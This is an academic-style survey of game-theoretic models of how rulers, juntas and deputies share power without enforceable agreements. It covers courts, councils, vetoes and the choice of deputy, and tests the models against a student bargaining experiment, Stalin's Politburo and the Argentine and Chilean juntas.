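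Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) argue that a deal shares power only if breaking it would hurt the ruler. Weak institutions cannot inflict that harm, but a challenger with its own armed strength sometimes can. In Luo's model, which makes this argument precise, the same ruler and opposition can settle on many different ceilings. Among ceilings that keep the peace, the opposition prefers a low one and the ruler a high one.

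### Suspicion and talk

The agreement is possible only if the opposition believes the ruler will stop raising her power before she reaches the limit. Suppose her power is now 30% and the limit is 50%. If the opposition trusts her to stop at 40%, it will accept 97% of the period's spoils. If it suspects that she will go to 50%, it wants 103%, which is more than she has. She then expects a fight as soon as the opposition is able to start one, so her best response is to raise her power as far as she can before that happens, just as the opposition suspected.

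At a power of 10%, she can offer enough of the spoils to satisfy even a suspicious opposition, but suspicion can still lead to a fight. If she thinks the opposition expects the worst of her, she knows she can satisfy it only up to a power of 27%. If she stayed there, she would have to give up all the spoils whenever the opposition could fight, and she would keep 46% on average. Going to the limit and fighting is worth 50%, so she does that. If the limit is 45% instead, staying put is worth 51% and fighting 44%, so suspicion doesn't lead to a fight.

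Both sides do worse in the fight than under any of the ceilings, so they seem to have a reason to renegotiate. Luo studies this with a test called renegotiation-proofness, which requires that after any event, the players have no other equilibrium that both would prefer. Renegotiation removes the fights that come from suspicion, but it also weakens every strict ceiling. Suppose the ruler breaks a ceiling of 30% by going to 41%. She can then propose a new ceiling of 41%, and the opposition will agree because it prefers that to a fight. Expecting this, she has no reason to respect the original ceiling, so only the loosest ceiling survives.

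A loose ceiling can itself cause a fight. If chances to grab power come 30% of the time instead of 10%, a ruler with a power of 30% can keep the peace under a ceiling of 33% by giving up 95% of the period's spoils. Under a ceiling of 41%, the ruler would have to give up 108%, more than the total available. A ruler and an opposition who can always renegotiate will therefore fight in this case, though they might have kept the peace if they could not renegotiate.

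More frequent chances to grab power can make a tighter ceiling possible because they make the opposition more willing to fight. With a limit of 50%, raising the frequency of these chances from 10% to 30% lowers the tightest possible ceiling from 27% to 24%. But at 30%, no limit guarantees that the two sides will share power. Luo concludes that a regime's designer can constrain the ruler as tightly as possible or guarantee peace, but not both.

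In reality, the ruler has some influence over how often these chances come. Luo and Rozenas argue in *Ruling the Ruling Coalition* that an autocrat can create such chances by giving the members of his coalition different information, which divides them.

The most important restriction in Luo's model is that only the opposition can start a fight. In the 2008 model the stronger partner removes the weaker one, but here the ruler can only wait, pay the opposition and grow stronger. If she could eliminate the opposition in a period when it could not fight back, she would have a strong reason to do so, and a ceiling on her power would not protect the opposition. The model therefore fits a partner who is hard to attack by surprise better than one the ruler could arrest overnight.

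The opposition also cannot build up its own strength. Paine, in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, considers deals that do strengthen it. More power helps the opposition defend its share, but also helps it overthrow the ruler. The ruler may therefore refuse to share at all, even if this triggers a revolt. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Economic Origin of Power Alternation*, model two parties that can each hold office and can both work to produce the country's income. A similar model in a conference programme of the American Economic Association implies that the parties can cooperate in the long run only if they take turns in office. Its historical example is the alternation of Whigs and Tories in England from 1688 to 1830.

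### When winning makes the winners stronger

The balance can also shift without anyone grabbing power. Karl Jandoc and Ruben Juarez published a model of this in 2017, and Jandoc's thesis, *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation*, sets it out. In each round, the winning coalition divides a prize, and each member's share adds to his power. Players look ahead to the coalition that will last.

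Suppose four players have powers of 1, 1.5, 8 and 10, the prize is 3, and majority rule applies. The losers survive, keep their power and can join a later coalition. The two strongest players form a coalition, and the stronger can drop his partner once he has more power than the other three players combined.

| | Equal shares: strongest player | Equal shares: other three | Proportional shares: strongest player | Proportional shares: other three |
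|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 10.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| After one round | 11.5 | 12 | 11.7 | 11.8 |
| After two rounds | 13 | 13.5 | 13.3 | 13.2 |

With equal shares, both partners grow by 1.5 in each round, so the strongest player always falls half a unit short of a majority. The pair lasts because of the two weak outsiders, even though they never win anything. With proportional shares, the strongest player grows faster than his partner and has a majority after two rounds. The pair is then self-enforcing when it forms but not later, because its winnings shift the balance between the partners, so a farsighted partner would not join.

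If the winners do eliminate the losers, the partner with 10 can remove the one with 8 immediately under either rule. Proportional shares then leave the partners' relative powers unchanged, and the thesis finds that the 2008 procedure still selects the rulers. Equal shares slowly bring the partners' relative powers closer together. Under majority rule the stronger partner always keeps his advantage, but with a higher threshold the narrowing gap can save the pair. At 55%, for example, the stronger partner starts with 55.6% of their combined power and could remove the weaker one, but after they divide one prize equally he has 54.8% and no longer can.

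Growth in power can take many rounds to undermine a larger coalition. In one of the thesis's examples, players with powers 17, 19 and 20 rule against two outsiders with powers 21 and 23. Each round, the rulers split a prize of 1 equally, which adds to their power. After 67 rounds, the two stronger rulers together hold more than half of all five players' power and can drop the third.

Growth can also make a winner a less attractive partner. Suppose shares are proportional to power, and the players with 1, 1.5 and 8 form a coalition against the one with 10. After one round, the player with 8 has grown to 10.3. His two small partners would now get a larger share by joining the player with 10, so they switch, and a round later they have the same reason to switch back. Jandoc proves that when losers survive and shares are proportional, no rule for choosing the winning coalition can satisfy self-enforcement,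 rationality and two further conditions: the choice must not change when everyone's power is multiplied by the same number, or when players with no power are added.

### Which shifts can a pair survive?

The three models locate the danger to a pair in different places.

| Model | What shifts the balance | What the weaker side can see | What can hold the pair together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Svolik | The dictator's grabs | Unreliable signs of them | A threat of rebellion that is still credible |
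| Luo | The ruler's grabs, up to a physical limit | Her exact power | Affordable payments, and in some cases a ceiling that both sides believe in |
| Jandoc and Juarez | Each winner's share of the prize | Everyone's exact power | Outsiders who deny the stronger partner a majority, or equal shares with a high threshold |

A ruler's small steps toward more power are dangerous in Svolik's model because her allies may miss them. In Luo's model, such steps give her no advantage, because the opposition notices even a slight breach of the ceiling on her power and may fight over it. If her power were hard to measure, the opposition could not tell a ruler at 33% from one at 36%. It would have to tolerate small breaches or sometimes fight when there was no breach, so a precise ceiling would probably be much harder to maintain.

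The models also differ on whether the weaker partner should worry about growth that doesn't change the ranking. In Jandoc's model, the weaker partner can grow every round and still lose his place, because his safety depends on how his partner compares with everyone else combined. In Luo's model, the opposition's response depends on how much further the ruler can go. It may tolerate a ruler who has reached 40% and can't go higher, but fight one at 30% who is on her way to 50%.

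None of the three lets both partners choose how much power to build up. *Elite Persistence, Power Struggles, and Coalition Dynamics* (Fan 2023) studies players who can choose to give up power, as General D did when he made himself weaker than C. Outsiders can do this in advance to deter a change of regime, which helps the weak survive but concentrates power in fewer hands. *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan 2025) studies players who can accumulate power, and finds that their incentive to do so is strongest when they are evenly matched with their combined competitors. This is a problem for a pair that relies on a high threshold, because the even balance that keeps each partner safe from the other also gives each the most to gain from becoming stronger.

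## What can restrain partners when no court can hold them to a deal?

In Luo's model, a ruler may take less power than she could because the opposition would fight her if she took more. Rulers and their allies can also make a bargain hold by forming a court or council, giving members a veto, or choosing partners who are unlikely to rebel.

### A court that can depose its leader

A man who wants to seize power needs helpers, but he can pay them only after he has won, when he no longer needs them as much. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) asks what could make such a leader's promises believable.

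The players are a leader, the captains who fight for him, and rivals who challenge him from time to time. Whoever rules collects a fixed revenue. Fighting is costly to a captain even if his side wins, so he fights only if he expects enough pay afterwards. Let p be his leader's chance of winning, c the cost of a battle to him, λ the average number of challengers per year, and r the yearly rate at which everyone discounts the future (Myerson uses other letters for some of these). The least a captain will accept per year is

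y = c(r + λ)/p.

In Myerson's numerical example, revenue is 90 a year, a battle costs each captain 5, a challenger appears every five years on average, and r is 5%. If both sides have 30 captains, each side has an even chance of winning, so each captain wants 2.5 a year. The winner pays out 75 a year and keeps 15. This bargain is worth 100 to a leader who has just won, taking into account that he may lose a later battle. If he pays nobody, he keeps the whole 90 a year until the next challenger defeats him, which is worth 360.

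Whether the leader pays depends on what the captains can do if he doesn't. The last column of the table gives the largest rival force, in captains, that a leader can face and still recruit anyone.

| Type of leader | What happens if he cheats a captain | Largest rival force |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute: his captains never confer | That captain leaves him | 12 |
| With a weak court: his captains confer | They all desert him at the next battle | 16 |
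| With a strong court: his captains confer and can depose him | He falls at once | 38 |

An absolute leader can secretly cut his payroll. With 30 captains at 2.5 each, he would prefer to go into battle with about 21 and keep the rest of the money. The remaining captains would not know that their chances had fallen, and captains who expect this will not join him. Under a weak court, the captains hear about the cheating, but the leader is punished only when the next challenger arrives. Cheating is then worth 360 to him and paying is worth 100, so he cheats. Under a strong court, cheating leaves him with nothing, so he pays and gets 100.

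If every leader recruits the force that suits him best against his rivals, each side in the example ends up with 30 captains. Against a force of that size, only a leader with a strong court can recruit anyone. Myerson proves that this result holds quite generally and fails only if extra troops add unusually little to the chance of winning. A leader therefore benefits from his captains' ability to depose him, because he could not recruit them without it.

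The captains also need some control over recruitment, since a leader who can always find new supporters has no reason to pay the old ones. Greed can also weaken the captains. If a court insisted on equal shares for all members, its founders would want fewer partners, and the forces in the example would settle at 18 captains instead of 30.

The court can restrain the leader only if the captains expect one another to act. A captain who thinks the others will stay loyal has no reason to turn on the leader alone, so the same game also has outcomes in which the court does nothing. Myerson acknowledges this and argues that culture and tradition determine which outcome people expect. Culture and tradition also determine whom the court protects, because its members may not care if the leader cheats someone they regard as an outsider.

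Ivan the Terrible and Stalin both terrorized their own courtiers. Myerson explains that an established tyrant can keep his courtiers from acting together by making them suspicious of one another. He treats such cases as exceptions in which the early supporters misjudged their leader. But if power can shift in small steps that allies cannot clearly see, as in Svolik's 2009 model, supporters could have chosen their leader sensibly and still ended up under a tyrant through later bad luck.

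### Councils that let allies see the accounts

Unlike Myerson's captains, a dictator's allies often cannot tell when he has cheated them, because they cannot see how much there was to share. Boix and Svolik's 2013 article *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* argues that councils, legislatures and ruling parties help because their members meet regularly and see enough of the government's business to judge whether the dictator is keeping the bargain.

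Suppose a dictator has promised his allies half of each year's revenue, which is 100 in a good year and 40 in a bad one (these numbers are illustrative and not from the article). After a good year he can claim that it was bad, pay them 20 and keep 80. If the allies never rebel over a payment of 20, he will always make this claim. If they sometimes rebel over it, they will also rebel in years when the claim is true.

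Suppose a rebellion succeeds half of the time and leaves the dictator with nothing. He gets 50 if he reports a good year honestly, or 80 if he reports it as bad and survives, so his chance of falling must be at least 37.5% to deter him from lying. Since only half of rebellions succeed, the allies must rebel three times out of four when he reports a bad year and gives them 20, even if the year really was bad. If a council sees the accounts, the allies can limit rebellion to years when he has cheated them. That threat removes his reason to cheat, so they never need to rebel.

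The council does not reduce the force the allies need. If rebellions succeed only 30% of the time, the dictator averages 56 from a false report even when the allies are certain to rebel, more than the 50 he gets from an honest one. The allies would know how much he had taken but could not stop him. Boix and Svolik conclude that such institutions work only while the allies can credibly threaten to rebel, and that they break down or never form if the dictator is too strong. A parliament that still meets may therefore no longer restrain anyone.

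### A veto for every member

Allies with a council also need a rule for how it decides. *Hobbesian Wars and Separation of Powers* (Li, Roland and Xie, 2023), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models a council of a king and at least two other people that can approve the persecution of its own members. Each period in the model has three steps.

1. Each ordinary member decides whether to fight for the throne. If anyone does, the king must fight too. All who fight lose their property, the winner becomes king, and the losers leave the game.
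2. The king says how many members he wants to persecute, and chance picks the names.
3. The members vote. A fixed number of votes against, e, is enough to block the proposal. If it passes, the king sells the victims' property, and newcomers take their seats.

Members not on the list have nothing to lose, so they vote for the proposal. If it takes three votes to block it, the king can safely name two victims. In general, if it takes e votes to block a proposal, he persecutes e − 1 members in every period.

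The members foresee this when they decide whether to fight. Let N be the number of seats, π each person's chance of winning when everyone fights, K the price the king gets for one victim's property, and β the discount factor. If a member's property yields 1 per period and everyone else always fights, fighting is worth

V = π(e − 1)K / (1 − βπ),

and staying out for one period is worth

(N − e)/(N − 1) × (1 + βV).

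The fraction in the second formula is the chance of escaping persecution. The next table applies the formulas to a hypothetical council of five with equal chances in a fight. The discount factor is 0.9, and the king gets half of the property's full value.

| Votes needed to block | Members persecuted | Value of fighting | Value of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.22 | 1.57 |
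| 3 | 2 | 2.44 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.66 | 1.07 |
| 5 (more than the four members have) | 4 | 4.88 | 0 |

If three or more votes are needed, each member fights when he expects the others to fight, and the war for the throne never ends. A two-vote requirement prevents this war here only because the property is not valuable enough to make fighting worthwhile. At a discount factor of 0.97, future income counts for more, so property fetches a higher price, and fighting is worth 4.14 compared with 3.76 for staying out.

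Only a rule that lets any single member block persecution removes the danger of perpetual war whatever the numbers are, because then nobody has to fear the king and the throne offers nothing worth fighting for. Li and colleagues stress that under the other rules perpetual war is a risk, not a certainty.

In the 2008 model of Acemoglu and colleagues, majority rule can protect members because each votes against a purge that would make him the next target. In the model discussed here, newcomers fill the empty seats, so a member who lets the king persecute a colleague is no more exposed than before and lacks the fear that held the three generals together.

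The council might also vote on its own rule. Suppose it now takes three votes to block a proposal. If the king sets the agenda, he proposes dictatorship, and all the members agree because they expect a war under either rule and dictatorship offers the winner more. If an ordinary member sets the agenda, the council adopts the individual veto. That rule then lasts no matter who sets the agenda, because any member can block a change to it.

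Judges can replace the individual veto under two conditions. Persecuting one member must hurt the rest of the elite enough, and the judges must have no prospect of joining the council themselves. A judge who might one day be king would have a reason to preserve the power to persecute.

Li and colleagues borrow an argument from Myerson and the political scientist James Fearon for why the king obeys the vote, rather than modeling it themselves. When a king openly breaks a known rule, everyone sees it at the same moment and can take it as the signal to rebel. The veto therefore relies on the same joint action as Myerson's court. As a stress test, Li and colleagues also assume that the king cannot promise to spare members who stay out of the fight.

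### A deputy who cannot judge his chances

A ruler can also make betrayal less likely through her choice of deputy. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), Egorov and Sonin argue that a more competent deputy is more dangerous because he can better judge when treason would benefit him, while a mediocre one is less sure of his judgment and stays loyal.

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, use a version in which the deputy's competence is the probability θ that he correctly judges whether the ruler is vulnerable. If she is, a safe policy that has drawbacks saves her, and a risky one brings her down. If she is not, either policy is fine. A deputy who sees signs of danger can warn her, or tell her that all is well and hope to do better under her successor.

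Suppose her enemies would pay him twice his present wage, and she would execute him if she survived his betrayal. He then betrays her if he is more than 50% sure that she is vulnerable. If q is the chance that she is vulnerable before anyone has looked for signs of danger, a deputy who sees such signs puts it at

qθ / (qθ + (1 − q)(1 − θ)).

With these payoffs, a deputy who sees signs of danger will betray the ruler if he is more than 50% sure she is vulnerable. This happens exactly when θ, the probability that he judges her situation correctly, is greater than 1 − q, where q is the probability that she is vulnerable. A ruler who is vulnerable 20% of the time can therefore trust a deputy who is right up to 80% of the time. A deputy who is right 90% of the time would be 69% sure after seeing signs of danger, and he would betray her. If she is vulnerable 40% of the time, she can trust only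 deputies who are right at most 60% of the time. Rulers who are vulnerable more often therefore have to accept less accurate deputies, even though they need good advice more.

Higher pay helps. If the second ruler raised the wage to three-quarters of what her enemies offer, she could trust a deputy who is right up to 82% of the time. Egorov and Sonin also cite a model by McMahon and Slantchev in which the ruler appoints the most competent general and keeps him in check by giving him too few resources.

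In their 2026 article, Egorov and Sonin add a process that gets worse over time, and use it to explain how a rational dictator can end up starting a disastrous war. Repression makes a challenge less likely, but it also makes a ruler's successor more likely to execute her if she falls, because he has reason to fear that she would return to power and repress again. With more to lose, she chooses deputies who know less, and her decisions get worse.

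This method secures loyalty but leads to bad policy. It also protects only the ruler, since it doesn't stop her from dismissing or killing a loyal deputy.

### When the deputy can become the ruler

In the vizier models, the danger comes from an outside enemy, and the deputy only decides whether to help him. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy*, a work in progress by Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo (2025), models a deputy who can take the ruler's place himself. It starts from the economics of firms, where a boss and an employee often rely on a relational contract, an understanding that each keeps because the relationship is worth more than the gain from breaking it. Unlike a boss, a dictator has no law to settle who is in charge. A deputy also can't simply resign, because the ruler may treat that as a betrayal and have him jailed or killed. If the ruler cheats him, he therefore responds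 by attempting a coup.

If the coup succeeds, the deputy becomes the ruler and must decide whether to take on a deputy of his own. In the version the three presented at the American Economic Association meeting in January 2026, this gives competent deputies another reason to rebel, because they would be better at keeping power afterwards.

In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, Gehlbach summarizes the results as three principles. A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why each might hold. Suppose a deputy gets nothing if he attempts a coup and fails, but rules alone on the ruler's old income if he succeeds. To keep him loyal, the ruler must pay him at least that income times his chance of success.

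| Case | Ruler's income alone | Deputy adds | Chance that a coup succeeds | Deputy's lowest pay | Ruler's net gain from having him |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average deputy | 60 | 30 | 40% | 24 | 6 |
| Average deputy, richer office | 100 | 30 | 40% | 40 | −10 |
| Average deputy, less able ruler | 60 | 30 | 60% | 36 | −6 |
| Poor deputy | 60 | 5 | 20% | 12 | −7 |
| Brilliant deputy | 60 | 45 | 80% | 48 | −3 |
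| Brilliant deputy, abler ruler | 60 | 45 | 50% | 30 | 15 |

The second and third rows show what Gehlbach calls the Idi Amin Principle, after the Ugandan dictator, who had no regular right-hand man and often served as his own defense minister. A ruler does without a deputy if the office is very lucrative or if she is too inept to be confident of defeating one.

The Molotov Principle is that rulers usually prefer an average deputy to a poor or brilliant one, as in the first row. It is named after Stalin's deputy Vyacheslav Molotov, who was neither a nonentity nor as brilliant as Leon Trotsky. The last row shows the Atatürk Principle, that able rulers are more willing to take on able deputies. Kemal Atatürk relied for most of his rule on İsmet İnönü, who later succeeded him as president of Turkey. Gehlbach considers such partnerships exceptional, because the right person also has to come along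 at the right time.

The model is unfinished, and three hand-picked examples do not test it. It describes a restraint that needs only two people, a ruler and a deputy. The restraint works only if the deputy has a real chance of taking power, which is also why the ruler might prefer to have no deputy.

### What changes when agreements bind

Partners need all these arrangements because no one can enforce their deals. In *Does the grand coalition form?*, Heitzig (2026) studies the opposite case, in which players sign binding agreements and the members of one agreement can join with others in a wider one. His main example is countries that link their carbon markets. Each agreement creates a surplus, which its members divide so that all of them gain. Signing requires everyone's consent. Heitzig considers one rule under which all affected members must consent to end an agreement, and another under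 which a single member can end it.

He proves that once an agreement covers everybody, nobody ever dissolves it, even if one member is free to do so, and however much or little the players care about the future. Ending a smaller agreement inside the general one also ends the general one, but a player who wanted that could have ended the smaller agreement before the general one took effect, and would then have had no reason to sign the general one.

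Such an agreement is sure to form if there are three players, or if the players care little enough about the future. In the junta game of Acemoglu and colleagues, by contrast, impatience always ended in one-man rule. Heitzig cannot rule out that four or more patient players will form and dissolve smaller groups forever. Everyone may want a general agreement, but each wants to sign it when its terms favor him, and the others then refuse. Heitzig proves that such a cycle cannot follow a fixed schedule, but whether it can continue at random is an open question.

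Enforcement is only one reason for this happier result. Heitzig's players also cannot eliminate one another, can make payments of any size, and all gain when the last outsider joins, whereas in the 2008 model each extra member only takes a share. Enforcement protects only the people who sign an agreement. They may still use it against someone they leave out, as A and B did against C when they could form a binding party.

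Two partners are the simplest case when agreements are binding. They have only one agreement to sign, and both gain from it, so they sign it and it lasts. Under majority rule, two partners are the hardest case if agreements are not binding.

### When there are only two partners

Myerson's strong court works because thirty captains can depose a leader whom none of them could depose alone, so he has to keep his word to all of them but need not fear any single one. With only two partners, one who is strong enough to remove the other for breaking a promise can also remove him for no reason.

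A single ally still has some hold over a leader who needs him in battle. Suppose one ally in Myerson's example brings the whole force, a case Myerson does not discuss. If the leader cheats him, the leader loses all his support for the next battle, even if nobody else hears about it. The ally therefore has the same power as a weak court.

With an ally worth 20 captains against rivals with 10, keeping the bargain is worth about 549 to the leader and cheating is worth 360, so he pays the ally. With an ally worth 30 against rivals with 30, the figures are 100 and 360, so he cheats. The ally's threat to leave works in the first case because his help makes victory likely and he asks for only 38% of the revenue. In the second case, an even contest, the leader needs the ally just as much, but the ally asks for so much of the revenue that the leader prefers to keep all of it for a few years and then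 be defeated.

Two partners can copy Boix and Svolik's council by opening their accounts to each other. This prevents quarrels over false suspicions, but a partner who finds that he has been cheated must be able to respond on his own.

A mutual veto between two partners is even weaker. Li and colleagues, borrowing from Myerson and Fearon, argue that a king respects a veto because the rest of the elite might rebel if he ignored it. When there is nobody else to rebel, a veto protects its holder only as far as the holder can resist alone, so the pair again needs a high winning threshold. Outsiders can sometimes act as the missing third member, as when losers keep their votes, but then the pair no longer settles everything between themselves.

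The relational contract can still restrain the ruler. The average deputy in the first row of the earlier table adds 30 and receives 24, so the ruler has 66 a year with him and 60 without him. If she refuses to pay him, she has 90 this year, but he then attempts a coup, and she has only a 60% chance of keeping her income of 60. She does better by paying him if her discount factor is above 0.44.

But she might arrest him before he can act. She would then have 90 this year and a safe 60 in every later year, so his threat of a coup would no longer protect him. She would still keep him if her discount factor were above 0.8, because arresting him would lose her the 6 a year that he earns for her beyond his pay. The 2008 model leaves out this reason to keep him.

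It is also easy to lose. A ruler who could safely arrest the deputy would have no reason to keep him if the deputy's contribution fell below 24, or if the ruler found someone who could do the same work for less.

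## Do people in experiments and real regimes behave as the models say?

The models assume that people can see several purges ahead and act accordingly. Karl Jandoc and Ruben Juarez tested this in an experiment published in 2019, in which 132 undergraduates at the University of Hawaii played a simplified version of the 2008 game for money.

### Three students and a five-dollar pot

In each game, three students had powers of 20, 35 and 45 and competed for a pot, usually of $5. They took turns proposing coalitions and voted on them under majority rule. Whoever remained at the end divided the pot in proportion to power.

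| Who rules in the end | Weak player (20) | Middle player (35) | Strong player (45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | $1.00 | $1.75 | $2.25 |
| Weak and middle | $1.82 | $3.18 | 0 |
| Weak and strong | $1.54 | 0 | $3.46 |
| Middle and strong | 0 | $2.19 | $2.81 |
| One player alone | $5 or 0 | $5 or 0 | $5 or 0 |

The students were in the same position as the generals with powers 3, 4 and 5, so the model predicts that all three stay.

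Each session had up to 15 games. Before each game the students joined new groups and drew new powers, so most of them played in every position. The first two games of each session were practice, which left 536 paid games across 11 sessions.

In the first few games, at least half of the groups ended with one student taking everything. All three players stayed in about 30% of the early games (the third to the eighth) and about 40% of the later ones. This increase is statistically significant, but the model predicts that all three will stay in every game, including the first.

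Play departed from the prediction in the opening proposals. The weak player proposed keeping all three players 60% of the time, the strong player 33% and the middle player 20%. The other opening proposals were to keep only two.

| Who offered a pair to whom | Share of the proposer's openings | How often the offer passed | How often the stronger partner then took everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak to middle | 34% | 92% | 79% |
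| Weak to strong | 6% | 100% | 92% |
| Middle to weak | 73% | 39% | 70% |
| Middle to strong | 7% | 92% | 100% |
| Strong to weak | 40% | 39% | 75% |
| Strong to middle | 27% | 35% | 88% |

The offers to weaker players are consistent with the model, because a refused offer does not lower the proposer's payoff. In the laboratory too, when the weak player turned down an offer to form a pair, the middle player still made $1.82 on average, about the same as the $1.80 he made by proposing to keep all three players.

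The acceptances do contradict the model, in which a farsighted weak player refuses every pair. Weak players accepted about two in five offers and also proposed pairs themselves, which led to the double purge that the model rules out.

In the early games, weak players who accepted the middle player's offer made about 40 cents on average, because only 22% of these pairs lasted, while those who refused made about 85 cents. Weak players learned from this, and the share of such offers that passed fell from 47% to 33%. But in the later games 39% of the pairs lasted, and weak players made about 71 cents by accepting and 72 cents by refusing. These averages come from only a few dozen pairs, so the change may be partly luck.

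The model does not explain why some pairs lasted. A middle player who spared his partner gave up $1.82 that he could have taken without risk. He may have thought this was fair, or hoped that others would spare him in later games when he drew a low power. But that hope cannot explain generosity in the last game, when the share of groups ending as pairs rose to 40%.

Jandoc and Juarez also sorted the students by which of three patterns best matched their choices. "Equilibrium" players did what the model prescribes. "Myopic" players joined stronger partners. "Best-response" players refused stronger partners but offered to pair with weaker players, hoping that some of those players would be myopic.

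| Type | All games | Early games | Later games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 44% | 41% | 55% |
| Best response | 33% | 30% | 26% |
| Myopic | 23% | 29% | 19% |

So more than three-quarters of the students saw the danger of a stronger partner. Dictatorships were still common because a minority of shortsighted players gave the others a reason to offer pairs. In a real junta, one shortsighted member could have the same effect on colleagues who see the danger.

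In the model, the size of the pot should not matter because it doesn't change anyone's share. In five sessions the last pot was $50, and in roughly two-thirds of those games all three players stayed in, compared with about 40% when the last pot was $5 or $20. With so few sessions the difference could be chance (p = 0.26), although a regression using all the games finds an effect. Raising the pot to $20 did not make all three players more likely to stay in. If large stakes do make people more careful, these experiments understate how well the model would predict behavior in a dictatorship, where a mistake can be fatal.

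The experiment's design makes the model look worse than it should. A proposal to keep all three players ended the game only if everyone accepted it, whereas a majority is enough in the 2008 model. One greedy player could therefore keep the contest going, and when the weak player proposed keeping all three, the game ended with all three only 57% of the time.

The other feature makes it look better, because with powers of 20, 35 and 45 the predicted outcome is also the kindest one. A student who disliked excluding people would therefore look farsighted. Jandoc and Juarez doubt that kindness explains much, because most students who could take everything did. An experiment with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10 would separate the two explanations, since the model then predicts that the three weaker players expel the strongest.

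### Buying loyalty round after round

The Hawaii students changed partners after every game, so nobody could build a following. Bausch (2015), in *Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory*, kept leaders and followers together for several rounds. Selectorate theory holds that a leader's policies depend on how many supporters he needs to stay in office. If he needs only a few, he can buy their support with private rewards. If he needs many, it is cheaper to provide public goods, which benefit everyone.

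In each round of the experiment, a leader played a game against another group, distributed the winnings within his own group and then stood for re-selection under rules that varied in how much support he needed. As the theory predicts, leaders who needed many supporters relied heavily on public goods, while leaders who needed few were more likely to reward particular people.

In later rounds, the leaders who needed few supporters also gave more private rewards to people who had backed them than to people who had not. Supporters of the other leaders got no such advantage. No contract obliged a leader to repay anyone. But unlike the stronger partner in a Hawaii pair, a leader who must be re-selected repeatedly has a reason to keep his supporters.

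However, leaders who needed few supporters kept more for themselves as the rounds went by. Bausch interprets this as a sign that they narrowed their coalitions once they were secure. This only loosely resembles the drift toward personal rule that Tullock expected, because followers in the experiment could withhold support from a leader but had no armed strength, and a leader could not remove them for good.

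### Stalin's Politburo

In their 2008 article, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin apply their model to the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's top committee. They count 40 people who joined it between 1919 and 1952, of whom only 12 lived to the end of that period. The Politburo had 17 of the other 28 executed. Two more killed themselves, one died in prison just after his arrest, and one was assassinated. Eleven of the 12 survivors still had seats after Stalin's death in 1953, and the other, Grigory Petrovsky, was the only man to leave the Politburo and live.

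These figures support two of the model's assumptions, that a purge is permanent and that the loser loses everything. They do not show whether the model correctly predicts who survives. To examine that, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin use the five-member group from the earlier succession example, with powers 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20, where the member with power 20 is Stalin.

The total is 42, so a winning coalition needs more than 21. Stalin has 20 and cannot win alone. The other four have 22 and could remove him, but the three weakest would then remove the member with 10, so he will not join them. Three or fewer of these four have at most 19 units and cannot win without Stalin. If Stalin formed a coalition with only some of the four, he could remove them, because they would have at most 19 units against his 20. No smaller winning coalition is stable, so all five stay.

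As in the earlier example, Stalin rules alone if any other member dies. If Stalin dies, the three weakest members remove the one with 10 units of power.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin match this to three episodes, and the last fits best. When Stalin died in March 1953, Lavrentii Beria took control of the police and security services and looked like the most powerful man in the country. His colleagues arrested him in June and had him executed in December. In the model, Beria is the member with 10, too strong for any of the others to trust as a partner but not strong enough to beat them all together.

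The second episode began when Andrei Zhdanov died in 1948. By then the Politburo had gone more than eight years without executing a member. Zhdanov's rivals then turned on his associates, and those killed included one Politburo member, Nikolai Voznesensky. A single death did end a long period of stability, as the model predicts. But the model also predicts that Stalin would remove everyone else, whereas most of the Politburo kept their seats.

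The earliest episode is the Great Terror of the late 1930s, which followed the suicides of Mikhail Tomsky and Sergo Ordzhonikidze. In the model, losing two members would set off a purge. But the purge could just as well have caused the suicides. Tomsky had lost his Politburo seat in 1930, and he shot himself in August 1936 after defendants at a show trial named him as an accomplice. The purge was already under way and probably drove him to it.

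The Terror illustrates the danger of helping with a purge. Stanislav Kosior, Vlas Chubar and Pavel Postyshev sat on the party commission that decided the fate of Nikolai Bukharin and Alexei Rykov in 1937. Stalin had all three shot two years later. In the model, farsighted men would have refused to take part. These three may have been shortsighted, or may have expected to die sooner if they refused.

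None of this tests the model, because Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin chose each member's power value after the events. The result depends on these values, and nobody has an independent measure showing that Stalin was twice as powerful as Beria. With the other four values unchanged, all five members are safe only if Stalin's power is between 19 and 22. Above that range he rules alone, and just below it the others join him in removing the weakest member. The prediction about Beria depends less on the exact number, since he falls at any power between 5 and 12.

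Whoever applies the model also chooses the number of players. In October 1952 Stalin replaced the Politburo with a Presidium of 25 people and named an inner Bureau of nine. A historian could reasonably start with five, nine or 25 players and assign them powers that lead the model to a different outcome.

Events after Beria's arrest fit the model less well. A coalition with powers 3, 4 and 5 should last, but Nikita Khrushchev pushed Georgii Malenkov out of the premiership in 1955 and drove him, Vyacheslav Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich from the leadership in 1957. Khrushchev had gained power in the meantime by placing his own people throughout the party, a change that a model with fixed powers can't represent. He also let his defeated rivals live, which made losing a power struggle less dangerous than it had been.

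### Counting juntas

One case chosen for its fit can't settle much, but a large sample could test one of the model's predictions. Acemoglu and colleagues expect three-person juntas and councils to be more common than two-person ones. A count would have to allow for another explanation, which is that many countries have an army, a navy and an air force. The junta that took power in Argentina in 1976 consisted of the commanders of the three services. Juntas of this kind would be common even if no member feared a partner.

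Chile is more informative, because the junta of 1973 also included the head of the national police. Under majority rule, a junta of four near equals should shrink to three. Augusto Pinochet did remove the air force commander, Gustavo Leigh, in 1978, but another air force general took his seat, so the junta still had four members. By then Pinochet dominated the junta and the four were no longer near equals, but a model based on their official positions would not have reflected that change.

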